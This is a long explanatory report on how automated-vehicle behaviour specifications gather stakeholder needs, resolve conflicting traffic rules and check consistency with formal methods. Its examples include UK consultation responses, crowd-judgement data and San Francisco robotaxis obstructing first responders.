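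Charles Fox, who applies game theory to encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles, argued that a car that creeps forward but always stops in time would fail as a compromise. Once people learn that the car always stops, they will step in front of it every time, so it needs a small but credible threat to make any progress. Fox allows that the threat could be milder than a collision. Another respondent suggested, partly to provoke debate, increasingly loud warnings or a spray of water. If the prospect of getting wet is enough to deter people, nobody has to accept a chance of injury, and the conflict becomes much smaller. The burden would still be unequal, because a deaf or blind pedestrian might get soaked without having noticed any warning.

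### Engineers as stakeholders

"Stakeholder" also has a narrower meaning in engineering, which can make a project sound more consultative than it is. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a development team can agree on what an automated vehicle should measure about its own performance while it drives. The process comes from autotech.agil, a German project with around 40 institutions from industry, research and the public sector. Its stakeholders all have engineering roles. Safety engineers choose scenarios and set safety requirements, system architects know how the parts connect, function experts know how each part can fail, and coordinators organise the discussions and the documentation.

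Their example is again a pedestrian crossing, where the safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect a pedestrian. The car cannot measure this directly while driving, so the function experts propose substitutes, such as the detection software's estimate of its uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. The engineers and function experts are the right people for this task because it concerns software interfaces, on which few pedestrians have a view. But pedestrians have a stake in how much uncertainty is allowed before the car treats the software as unreliable, and Schubert and colleagues leave such thresholds out of their process.

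They report that defining roles and holding workshops helped, because engineers had often not known what information their colleagues needed from them. However, a developer could hold these workshops and record every stakeholder's agreement without consulting anyone outside the project. For requirement 1, it therefore helps to distinguish the people affected by the vehicle, who are the source of needs, from the engineers, who translate those needs into requirements and check whether the vehicle can meet them.

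### Ways of gathering needs

Developers have at least six ways of finding out what people outside the project need.

| Method | What it captures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading law and court decisions | Duties and priorities with public authority behind them | Courtesy, local custom, the meaning of vague terms |
| Public consultation | Reasons, conflicts, needs that only specialists know about | People without an organisation to write for them |
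| Surveys | How common a view is in a defined group | Situations nobody thought to ask about |
| Paid judgements of recorded or simulated driving | Trade-offs in concrete scenes | How the encounter feels from outside the car |
| Workshops and interviews | Detailed reasoning and hidden assumptions | Anyone who was not invited |
| Complaints after deployment | Problems that developers did not foresee or fix | Incidents that nobody had time to report |

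### What the Law Commissions heard

The edging question was one of three "sample questions" the commissions used to explore when automated vehicles should depart from the rules of the road, according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*. The other two were about mounting the pavement and exceeding the speed limit.

Of the 124 respondents who discussed the pavement, 70 (56%) would let a vehicle mount it to make way for an emergency vehicle, 64 (52%) to avoid a collision, and 46 (37%) to keep traffic flowing. Supporters mostly argued that an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver. Transport Systems Catapult, a British technology centre, replied that swerving would very rarely be the best response where the speed limit is 30 mph, and that the sensors might not detect someone coming out of a building.

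Brake, a road safety charity, began one answer with "Never", but accepted elsewhere that a vehicle could mount the pavement slowly for an ambulance if its developer had demonstrated that this was safe. A rule that sounds absolute can have exceptions once somebody describes the circumstances, which supports Salem and colleagues' advice to collect norms first and reconcile them in specific scenarios.

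On speeding, 123 respondents split about evenly between never allowing it and sometimes allowing it within the tolerance that police apply, which is 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph where the limit is 30. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) objected that this tolerance does not make 35 mph acceptable, because police set it to allow for imprecise measuring equipment and to concentrate on worse offenders. A car at 35 mph has 36% more kinetic energy than at 30. Zurich Insurance, however, warned that cars that cannot keep pace with legal traffic could frustrate other drivers and make the road less safe.

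The RAC, a motoring organisation, submitted a poll of 2,201 motorists. Of these, 68% would let an automated vehicle exceed the speed limit within the tolerance to maintain traffic flow, 75% to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit, and 85% for safety. The poll is better evidence of how common a view is than 123 self-selected replies, but only among motorists. Pedestrians bear much of the risk from a faster car, and those who do not drive were not polled.

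In Disability Equality Scotland's own poll, 28 people (80%) said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. This suggests that only about 35 people answered, too few to establish what disabled people in Scotland think. But one respondent pointed out that deaf and blind pedestrians might not know that an emergency vehicle is nearby, so they would have no reason to expect a car on the pavement. A larger poll of motorists could easily have missed this problem.

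The responses to the consultation were also lopsided. Developers and manufacturers sent 15% of them, and the legal profession another 15%. Disability groups sent 2%, or three or four responses, and so did the police and emergency services. Cycling UK (2019) complained that the industry, academics and most of government had "routinely excluded" pedestrians' and cyclists' groups from discussions about automated driving, and that the commissions had left it out of their own preliminary talks. The 56% and the 37% are therefore not reliable measures of public opinion. The consultation is more useful for its arguments, several of which a developer could turn directly into requirements.

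The wording of a question also affects the answers. The commissions' definition of edging included a chance of injury, and many respondents found the idea shocking. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed a vehicle to edge through people who were walking, but not towards people standing still. Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching them. A behaviour specification would need both distinctions, but a count of those for and against does not show them.

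### Recent surveys and interviews

Golchoubian and Azad (2025), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people online about a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians. Participants rated how safe different behaviours would feel. Even in a space without lanes or crossings, they expected the cart to follow common traffic rules when it met a group of pedestrians. This is modest evidence that people use traffic rules as a guide to good behaviour away from roads, though the participants only imagined the encounter.

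People's survey answers can also depend on whether they respond as customers or as citizens. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a literature review, describes a mismatch between what people want for society and what they want for themselves. Respondents were more willing to use vehicles with "selfish algorithms", and would pay extra for them. A manufacturer that surveys people only as customers will therefore probably hear more about protecting passengers than if it surveyed the same people as citizens.

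In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and six from industry. The experts watched a video in which an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. The researchers asked what everyone involved would do next and why.

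The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the double lines when strict compliance would undermine other values. The researchers used the interviews to derive 13 categories of reasons that a vehicle should consider, including efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Interviews like these suit the early stages of a specification because they show which considerations compete in a scene and how a knowledgeable person would weigh them. However, the experts described the cyclist's reasons second-hand, and a cyclist might have said more about how it feels when a car pulls out to pass and less about the meeting.

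### Paid judgements of simulated driving

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, asked people to judge driving directly. They created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed pairs of videos of the same scenario to 65 paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The annotators made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair. Chang and colleagues later used this dataset to test a ranking of rules.

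Helou and colleagues measured agreement on each pair of drives as the difference between their vote counts, divided by the total votes. A value of 0 means an even split and 1 means unanimity. In 763 pairs (45%), agreement was above 0.8, so more than 90% of annotators chose the same drive. In 180 pairs (11%), it was 0.2 or less, so at most 60% did. The researchers chose scenarios that forced trade-offs between rules, so people would probably agree more often about everyday driving. Still, in some scenes there is hardly a majority view for developers to adopt.

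The judgements exposed gaps in rules that experts had written without seeing the data. The experts' 14 rules covered keeping clear of pedestrians and slowing down for anyone in the car's path, but not yielding at a pedestrian crossing. The researchers noticed this after examining pairs of drives in which someone was using a crossing. In another pair, one drive passed very close to a vehicle on the right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts had ranked keeping to the correct side above clearance, but all 14 annotators preferred the drive that strayed.

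A majority can also be a poor guide. In one pair of videos, the car hit a vehicle in one and a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. The other five may have misread the videos, which did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Two statistical models trained on the annotators' choices nevertheless selected the collision with the vulnerable road user as the better outcome. The experts' ranking ruled out this mistake because it treated collisions with vulnerable road users as worse than every other violation.

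The choice of annotators also matters. Each needed more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, which excludes children, most blind people and anyone who gets about mainly on foot or by bicycle. In one scenario, the car could change lanes to leave more room for pedestrians on the pavement. All 14 annotators preferred the drive that stayed in its lane, and the researchers concluded that the experts' clearance threshold might be too strict. PACTS, however, argued in its response to the Law Commissions (Norbury) that vehicles must make vulnerable road users *feel* safe, for instance by not passing them closely or at speed. Experienced drivers watching a video are not well placed to judge how safe a pedestrian feels. A useful next step would be to show pedestrians the same scene from the pavement and ask how safe they would feel.

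### A need that surfaced late in San Francisco

Complaints can reveal what other methods have missed, but only once the cars are on the road. In 2023, Cruise and Waymo were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. State regulators tracked collisions but not interference with fire engines, so the fire department kept its own log. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* counted at least 39 reports since January, including one of robotaxis driving through emergency tape into a street strewn with damaged electrical wires. By August there were about 55, according to Mission Local (2023). The department first filed them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports, then renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June.

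The companies had already been in contact with the emergency services. At a hearing, Waymo told state regulators that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco, and had developed features from their feedback. But the city's fire and police officials complained at the same hearing that the training did not address current problems. In City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), they asked the companies to hold workshops with emergency crews to improve how the cars respond to things such as caution tape, sirens and officers directing traffic. They also pointed out that eye contact and a simple gesture are much faster than a call to a remote operator. Later that month, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger went to hospital. Cruise agreed to take half its fleet off the city's streets, as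 Hetzner (2023) reported in *Fortune*.

The problem returned on a larger scale during a power cut on 20 December 2025. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stationary Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Over about five hours, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. During an emergency the previous June, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

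The power cut also shows that complaints are incomplete. The city identified 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo disclosed that its 829 vehicles in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m. The city's and Waymo's figures are not directly comparable, since one report could cover several cars and some stops may have inconvenienced nobody, but the reports clearly captured only a small part of what happened. SFMTA explains that staff put their core duties first, so complaints are likely to be least complete during emergencies, when blocked roads do the most harm.

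After the power cut, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and blamed a surge in requests for remote assistance, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. In July 2026, three years after San Francisco's firefighters began their log, the US road safety regulator NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency's head described the firefighters' complaint as a safety defect, calling the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", as Carrier Management (2026) reports. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, uses the same term.

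Some researchers now ask first responders about their needs, though they could have done so sooner. Criminal Justice Online (2025) describes a white paper based on surveys of 378 police officers and other first responders, focus groups, and expert interviews. The white paper distinguishes direct encounters, such as getting into a vehicle to reach a victim, from indirect ones, such as guiding a vehicle with hand signals.

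### Whether the law is enough

Some people would say that developers need none of these methods because the law already represents what the public wants. Elected legislators make it or delegate the task, courts correct it, and it applies to people who never answer a survey. Transport for London and others told the Law Commissions that the same road rules should apply to human drivers and automated vehicles. The Metropolitan Police went further, wanting automated vehicles to obey all relevant law and leave any deviation to a person on board.

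San Francisco's experience partly supports this view. The California Vehicle Code already requires drivers to yield to emergency vehicles with lights and sirens, and forbids them to drive over fire hoses or park within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway. A human who fails to yield is fined $490. Anyone who read these sections before deployment would have found much of what the fire department later complained about. Any traffic code would also have supplied the pedestrian crossing rule that the experts forgot in *The Reasonable Crowd*.

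But these sections do not specify how quickly a remote operator has to answer the telephone, or how a firefighter should get a stationary car to move. More generally, the law has few rules about courtesy. PACTS, a strong supporter of compliance with traffic law, also wants automated vehicles to avoid frightening people. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders warned of conflicts between vehicles that follow the rules and human drivers whose local social norms depart from them.

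Custom is a doubtful guide, however, because it includes bad habits. In the dispute over speeding, the legal limit, the speed police tolerate and the speed most motorists drive are all different, and each may have some public support. Someone has to decide which of them represents the public's need, because the statute does not settle that question.

People with little voice may have had little influence on the traffic code, but they also had little influence on the consultation, and none on a dataset that only experienced drivers could label. Replacing law with preference data could easily leave them worse off, since the law gives a child at a crossing a right that no majority of annotators can remove. It seems best to treat the law as a minimum, use the other methods to fill in what it leaves open, and deliberately seek out the people each method tends to miss.

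### Who may settle conflicts

Once needs are gathered, they must still be reconciled, and Salem and colleagues give this job to systems and requirements engineers. Two developers also asked the Law Commissions for discretion over use of the pavement. FiveAI thought that some vehicles could avoid it entirely without this being a rule for all, and Volvo thought the answer should depend on whether the pavement is part of the vehicle's operational design domain. Engineers know best what a vehicle can manage, but they usually work for the manufacturer or the operator, which is a party to many of the conflicts. It would be odd, for example, to let Wayve settle its own disagreement with Deafblind UK about edging.

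The public could decide more directly, through polls or preference data. The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, called for "a bigger conversation" about which rules drivers may break to avoid something worse. Such a debate could show where people agree. But a vote is a poor way to settle disagreements, because motorists outnumber wheelchair users and a wrong decision would harm the two groups unequally.

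That leaves regulators, who can weigh a minority's safety against a majority's convenience and are accountable for the result. Urban Transport Group, which represents transport authorities, told the Law Commissions that safety standards should be set nationally and transparently, on the advice of a specialist regulator. The commissions' 2022 final report, as summarised by the Scottish Law Commission, provides for a forum on road rules and for an equality impact statement from the company responsible for each vehicle. These seem sensible ways to bring in outside needs while leaving the decision with a public body. Engineers would still settle details that affect nobody's safety or rights, such as how smoothly the car pulls away.

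Regulators can overlook needs too, as California's did when they counted collisions but not blocked fire engines. San Francisco's agencies therefore want the state to require operators to consult them on emergency plans and to disclose where and for how long their cars stop. The agencies report that companies collaborate most readily while a permit decision is pending. In July 2026, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors also proposed fines for vehicles that impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Firefighters had been explaining what they needed since 2023, so listening better would probably not have been enough without someone who could make the companies act.

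## Whether a specification can stay consistent across scenarios

Regulators and engineers settle conflicts between stakeholders for particular circumstances, such as a van blocking the lane on a quiet street. Developers then have to combine all these decisions into one specification. Under the third of the nine requirements, that specification must represent the stakeholder requirements consistently in every scenario considered. This is easy for one pedestrian crossing but much harder for a town, and it doesn't guarantee that the specification is safe.

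### Consistent, complete and correct

A specification is consistent if it contains no contradiction, complete if it covers every relevant condition, and correct if it describes what the stakeholders want. Two rules for a traffic light show how far apart these properties can be:

1. If the light is red, the car stops at the line.
2. If the light is green, the car drives on.

A rule to stop at a red light and a rule to drive on at a green one are consistent because the light is never red and green at once. But in a power cut the light is dark, and neither rule applies. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) points out that a vehicle needs some rule for defective lights, or it could stay stopped forever. A developer might therefore add a rule that the car drives on when the light is dark. The specification would then have exactly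 one instruction for each state of this simplified light, so it would be consistent and complete for those states. But it would also cause crashes, because drivers on the side street would have a dark light too and might also drive on.

Salem and colleagues similarly confirmed that their specification for a zebra crossing was consistent, then found that it allowed the car to hit a pedestrian.

Authors define consistency and correctness differently, which can mislead a reader. Becker (2024), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, reports that requirements engineers usually define correctness as consistency plus completeness. By that definition, the three traffic-light rules might count as correct. He adds that engineers can define completeness only relative to something else, such as the results of an earlier hazard analysis. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic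 Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, call a digital rule "consistent" if it means the same as the legal text it came from. A rule set that meets this definition could still contradict itself if the legal text does.

### How sound rules collide

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues describe the basic pattern of conflict between rules in a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). Two rules, "if a, then b" and "if c, then d", conflict only when a and c both hold but b and d cannot both hold. Reviewing each rule separately will therefore not reveal the conflict.

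Alves and Schwammberger give an example from traffic law. Most countries require cars to stop at a red light, but many also have a green arrow that allows drivers to turn right on red if there is enough space. Here a is "the light is red", b is "the car does not enter the junction", c is "there is a green arrow and enough space", and d is "the car may enter to turn right". When a and c are both true, the first rule forbids the car from entering the junction, but the second allows it to enter to turn right.

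This conflict is fairly mild, because a car that waits breaks neither rule. It becomes a conflict between duties if the specification also forbids holding up traffic without good reason. The German rules on right of way and merging in turn, described earlier, conflict more directly.

The rules "if a, then b" and "if c, then d" are logically consistent even when b and d are incompatible, because a drive can satisfy both as long as a and c never coincide. Software that only searches for a drive that breaks no rule will therefore find one of these and pass the rules as consistent. To detect the conflict, the check has to require a and c to occur together.

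Rules can also differ without conflicting. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) compares British and American traffic rules. The British rule requires number plates at the front and rear, and the American rule requires one at the rear, so a car with both plates complies in both countries. The rules about which side of the road to drive on do conflict, so the specification has to include the country as a condition.

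#### Exceptions and special rules

Many apparent conflicts between rules are exceptions. A red light with a green arrow is still a red light, so the special rule for the arrow applies to a subset of the cases that the general rule covers. Under the legal principle of *lex specialis*, the special rule overrides the general one, but in software the override must be stated explicitly.

Engineers can write an exception into the general rule ("if the light is red and there is no green arrow") or use a logic in which a stronger rule overrides a weaker one, as Bhuiyan and colleagues did for Queensland's overtaking rules. *SanDRA* (2025), a planner in which a language model proposes actions, instead checks each action against all its formalised traffic rules, joined with "and". If an engineer forgot an exception and two rules conflicted, no action could satisfy them all.

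Some exceptions have no complete list. The German safe-distance rule, for instance, applies only "generally". Exceptions include driving in a convoy and starting off after waiting in traffic, but lawyers cannot list them all. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the rule, one for detecting definite compliance and one for detecting definite violations:

- A drive definitely complies if every vehicle outside a convoy keeps its distance.
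- A drive definitely violates the rule if a vehicle outside a convoy fails to keep its distance while travelling faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h).

A car that follows too closely at 20 km/h neither definitely complies with the rule nor definitely violates it, so a person would have to judge it. This approach acknowledges that the rule is vague, but it requires the two versions to be consistent with each other. Westhofen and colleagues show that if an engineer forgets to mention convoys in the second version, a lorry driving close behind another in a convoy at 60 km/h both definitely complies with the rule and definitely violates it.

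#### One word with two readings

The same word can also mean different things in two scenarios. Westhofen and colleagues note that "distance" can be spatial, temporal or even social, and that it took a legal analysis to establish that the German rule means spatial distance. Suppose one engineer specifies a minimum distance of two seconds for a motorway scenario, and a colleague specifies five metres for a car park. Each scenario is consistent on its own, but both might apply in a motorway service area. There, a car travelling at 5 km/h with a two-second gap is less than three metres from the car ahead, which meets the first requirement but violates the second.

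Using two words for the same thing causes the opposite problem. If some rules refer to a "gap" and others to a "distance", software will not compare those rules unless someone has stated that the words are synonyms, so a real conflict could go undetected.

### Why scale makes this harder

A specification with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check for conflicts, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. The table gives the number of pairs for the 15 rules that Censi and colleagues used, the 111 that Westhofen and colleagues formalised for German motorways alone, and the 200 that Censi and colleagues expected a full rulebook to need.

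| Rules | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 455 |
| 111 | 6,105 | 221,815 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

An analyst who spent five minutes on each pair of rules could check a set of 15 rules in about nine hours, but a set of 200 would take about 1,660 hours, or most of a working year.

Three rules can conflict even if every two of them are compatible, so checking rules in pairs is not enough. For example, a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line should leave the cyclist plenty of room, stay on its side of the line and not hold up the traffic behind. It can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three. Following slowly holds up the traffic, passing with plenty of room means crossing the line, and squeezing past without crossing it leaves the cyclist too little room.

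The same three rules would not conflict on a wider road, so developers also have to consider the conditions in which rules apply. Ten conditions that are each either true or false, such as whether the road is wide and whether it is wet, have 1,024 combinations. Checking each of the 19,900 pairs of rules under every combination would take more than 20 million checks. Most of these would be trivial, since a rule about farm animals rarely applies at the same time as a rule about motorway slip roads, but a person or a program would still have to dismiss them.

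### What automated checks do and find

#### Traffic Sequence Charts

Becker developed a check for requirements written as Traffic Sequence Charts, a formal language that looks like a series of road sketches. A requirement has three parts: a history that leads up to a situation, a future that completes the trigger, and a consequence that must hold during that future. For example, the history might show one car closing in on another, the future might show it overtaking, and the consequence might show the lane it must use.

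Becker first requires that each chart's trigger actually occur at least once, which avoids the empty kind of consistency described above. For a set of charts, the method then works as follows:

1. The software asks whether the triggers of all the charts in the set can occur together. To answer yes, it must construct a trajectory that a real car could drive, with limits on steering and sideways acceleration.
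2. If they can, the software asks whether the consequences can hold as well. Here it relaxes the physics and checks positions only at the start and end of each step, so almost any movement in between is allowed.
3. If no trajectory exists even under these lenient conditions, the software reports a conflict.

The method uses a strict test for whether the situation can arise and a lenient test for whether the rules can be satisfied. It should therefore not produce false alarms, but it misses some real conflicts.

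Becker used motorway rules that Esterle had already formalised, to avoid designing a test that suited the method. He translated those that apply to two-lane motorways into nine charts. The method checks every subset of charts once for each chart in it, so nine charts require up to 2,304 checks and 15 would require up to 245,760. The software had to solve only 467 of the 2,304, about a fifth, and inferred the rest. For instance, if two triggers cannot occur together, the software does not need to check any larger set that contains both. The analysis took about 80 seconds on a laptop, and the software never had to solve a set of more than three charts.

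The software found that three of the nine charts conflicted with one another. One chart required cars to stay in the right-hand lane, which left no way to apply the two charts about changing lanes. Those two charts also conflicted with each other because of how Becker had translated the ban on overtaking on the right, which has an exception for acceleration lanes. His chart had the forbidden manoeuvre as the trigger and the exception as the consequence, so it required any car that overtook on the right to be on an acceleration lane. That is logically accurate, but an engineer would probably not expect a ban to take this form.

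These look more like faults in the translation than contradictions in German traffic law. They are still worth finding, because a developer would implement the translation. In a second experiment, Becker analysed a specification written by a student with no expertise in formal methods, and the check was again best at finding formalisation errors. The most common fault he reports is a jump between two consecutive sketches that would require a vehicle to teleport.

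The method's main weakness is that it passes a set of charts if it finds a single successful trajectory. The software can choose the width of the lanes, so it could pass the rules about the cyclist by choosing a wide road. It would find the conflict only if someone had specified a narrow one. The trajectory also includes the other vehicles, so rules that pass may be compatible only when other drivers cooperate. Becker does not claim that the result proves consistency, and aims only to find real conflicts early. The example is also limited to nine rules on a two-lane motorway, which is much simpler than a town with cyclists, trams and parked vans.

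#### Timed automata

Alves and Schwammberger propose finding conflicts in a "Digital Highway Code", a version of the traffic code that computers can process. They start with two rules from the UK Highway Code. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. Rule 170 requires them to watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap.

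Each rule is first drawn as a flowchart and then turned into a timed automaton, a machine that moves between states when certain conditions hold and uses clocks to measure time. The automaton for rule 170 has four states: away from the junction, at the junction, checking for a gap, and on the junction. The car can enter the last state only if no collision threatens, no pedestrian is ahead and the gap is large enough.

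The plan is to run the automata for many rules side by side in UPPAAL, a program that explores the states a system can reach. A conflict would be any reachable state in which one rule forbids what another allows. This could catch problems that depend on the order of events, such as a light that changes while the car is waiting for a gap. However, the 2022 paper is a research preview, and the check had not yet been run. The number of combinations could also become a problem, since 15 automata with four states each have up to about a billion joint states, not counting the clocks.

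*Requirements for the Behaviour Specification of Automated Vehicles* leaves the size of a safe gap undefined for now, because the size depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. While it stays undefined, the check cannot detect a conflict that arises only on a wet road, where a gap long enough for one rule may be too short for another.

#### Description-logic reasoners

The reasoner used by Salem and colleagues works on a model of one scene at a time. It is good at catching category mistakes and statements recorded as both true and false.

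The approach of Salem and colleagues is less suited to conflicts between manoeuvres. The rules they print only conclude that a manoeuvre applies. If one rule concluded that the car should stop and another that it should drive on, the reasoner would list both as options unless an engineer had stated that the two are mutually exclusive. Listing several options is often right, since a specification may leave the planner a choice, but the reasoner cannot distinguish an intended choice from two incompatible duties. Salem and colleagues suggest adding temporal logic for more detailed scenarios.

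#### Conditions nobody modelled

None of these methods can detect a condition that is missing from its model, even with more computing power. If nobody included an unlit traffic light, a chart cannot show it, an automaton has no state for it, and a reasoner treats it as unknown. Salem and colleagues therefore rely on safety analyses, expert review and data from vehicles in service to find missing conditions.

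Formalising a traffic rule in two ways can reveal some errors. Wan and colleagues write a rule as a temporal-logic formula and as a state machine, then check whether the two behave identically. They also derive properties from the state machine and test the formula against them. Any difference means at least one version is wrong, but both could contain the same misreading of the rule, especially if the same person wrote them.

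Language models can check rules that nobody has formalised, though the evidence so far is mixed. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) tested this on written rules for the behaviour of AI models, not vehicles. When a language model only looked for conflicts among related rules, it reported 221, of which three were valid. When it also had to consider exceptions and other context, it reported 13, of which five were valid. A developer could easily review 13 reports, but the figures do not show how many conflicts the model missed.

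Using language models to formalise the rules carries a different risk, which is that they may add axioms that are absent from the legal text. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which tests a method on 150 Texas traffic rules, cites earlier findings that language models do this. An invented axiom could create a conflict that the law does not contain, or hide a real one, for example by wrongly stating that two conditions never occur together.

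### The congruence problem

Even a specification without contradictions can fail because engineers and lawyers understand its words differently. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem, which they encountered while working with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company to formalise German motorway rules.

In the "semiotic triangle", a model from the study of language, a symbol such as the word "vehicle" stands for a concept, and the concept refers to a set of things in the world, called referents. Two people's understanding is congruent if they mean the same things by the same words. Formally, if C(s) is the set of things that a person includes under the symbol s, then C₁(s) = C₂(s) for every symbol the two people share.

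For example, a lawyer may count a tram as a vehicle, while an engineer might train the car's detection software only on pictures of road vehicles. The rule "keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead" then looks the same to both, and every consistency check will pass, but the car may drive too close to a tram. To find the cause, someone has to trace the error from the road test back to the choice of training data and compare that choice with the lawyer's definition.

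Keeping a specification consistent across scenarios is hard partly because many people handle each concept. A lawyer interprets the law, a requirements engineer turns the interpretation into requirements, programmers implement them, and test designers decide what counts as a pass. Each can slightly change the meaning without noticing.

Westhofen and colleagues address this problem by building complicated terms from simple ones. If everyone agrees on "distance", "preceding" and "vehicle", they should also agree on "distance to the preceding vehicle". This seems sensible but requires many definitions. The team identified more than 160 relevant rules and needed over 600 terms to formalise them. They assumed that the car could observe about half of the terms directly and defined the rest. Fewer than 60 terms could not be completely formalised, about half of them because the legal concept was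 vague. Yet these terms appear in so many rules that the team could completely formalise only 62% of those they translated.

The chain of definitions also has to stop somewhere. The team stopped at "vehicle" because they assumed the car's sensors and software could recognise one. If this assumption is wrong, everything built on it is wrong too.

Data can help make a vague term more precise, but it does not settle what the term should mean. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguity to Precision*, use safety-critical events at six intersections in three Chinese cities to set thresholds for expressions such as "not impede". Such thresholds can help engineers identify when traffic becomes dangerous, but a court could still decide that a driver had impeded someone without creating any danger.

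Westhofen and colleagues aim in practice for a system that classifies a drive as lawful only when a legal expert would agree. They do not expect perfect agreement between the system and the experts, so the system may be too strict, but it should not classify a violation as lawful. They also assume, optimistically, that legal experts agree with each other. When courts differ, developers have to choose one valid reading of the law and use it throughout the project.

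### Resolving conflicts in advance or on the road

Once developers have found a conflict, they can resolve it in two ways. Salem and colleagues would have experts resolve it in advance for each scenario and record their reasons. Censi and colleagues would give the car a general priority order to apply on the road whenever rules conflict.

Resolving conflicts by scenario lets experts consider the circumstances. For example, they can decide that a car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van if the opposite lane is clear, but not to overtake a moving cyclist. However, the car will meet situations nobody considered, and scenarios overlap. If the cyclist is riding past the van, both decisions seem to apply, and they contradict each other. Each new scenario can therefore conflict with the old ones, so developers have to compare the scenarios as well as the rules. The equivalence classes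 in *SOCA*, described earlier, avoid this overlap because each case belongs to exactly one class, but only for the features that the analyst has listed.

A general order can produce an answer in situations nobody considered, as long as the rules can score the available options. If the order is total, it also cannot give contradictory instructions, because it ranks every outcome as better than, worse than or equal to every other. But this consistency is easy to achieve and does not mean the answers are good, since an order that ranks comfort above safety would be equally consistent.

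Ordering rules by legal force is appealing because the order does not depend on engineers' preferences. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* sorts traffic rules into four priority levels by how binding they are. This resolves conflicts between a legal duty and advice, but not between the red light and the green arrow if both rules are equally binding. Developers then need to know which rule is the exception.

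A general order is also hard to extend. Censi and colleagues describe adding a rule as "potentially destructive" and show that developers can be sure of keeping the existing preferences only if they put the new rule below all the others. A rule about comfort can go there, but a rule about keeping clear of school buses belongs near the top, where it could reverse decisions that developers had already checked. They would then have to repeat much of the earlier analysis.

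Salem and colleagues object that the order itself depends on assumptions about context, so developers still have to document it in advance. Alves and Schwammberger go further and argue that no priority order can hold globally, because the right priorities depend on the situation. That seems too strong, since Chang and colleagues' fixed ranking, described earlier, usually matched the majority's choice. A general order can be a reasonable default, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only method.

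The two approaches work best together. Developers could use a general order as the fallback and resolve the common or dangerous conflicts by scenario, recording each departure from the order as an exception. They would have to check those exceptions against one another, but there should be far fewer exceptions than scenarios. The car should also record each time it has to break one rule to satisfy another. Otherwise, if the planner always picks the least bad option, a conflict can go unnoticed for years because observers see only what the car does.

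## Which description of the road the specification should refer to

A search for contradictions between rules works only if all the rules describe the road in the same terms. The fourth of the nine requirements is therefore that a specification must refer to one consistent description of the environment. Developers can choose from several descriptions, and their choice affects how many rules they must write and which mistakes they are likely to make.

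### When "near the crossing" means two things

Suppose a specification contains the rule "if a pedestrian is near the crossing, the car stops". Two engineers each describe a scenario at the same zebra crossing. Both divide the pavement into zones and take "near" to mean the zone next to the stripes, but one uses 5-metre zones and the other uses 15-metre zones. A pedestrian standing 8 metres from the stripes is near the crossing only in the second description, so the car stops only in the second scenario. A reasoner that checked each scenario separately would find no contradiction.

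This could easily happen with the ontology that Salem and colleagues built. Their fact "pedestrian near pedestrian crossing" specifies no distance, so whether it holds depends entirely on how the engineers laid out the zones. A consistent description prevents one kind of error, but the definitions in it can still be wrong. Salem and colleagues used the same grid of zones in both of their scenarios, yet the first version of their specification still let the car hit a pedestrian who crossed early.

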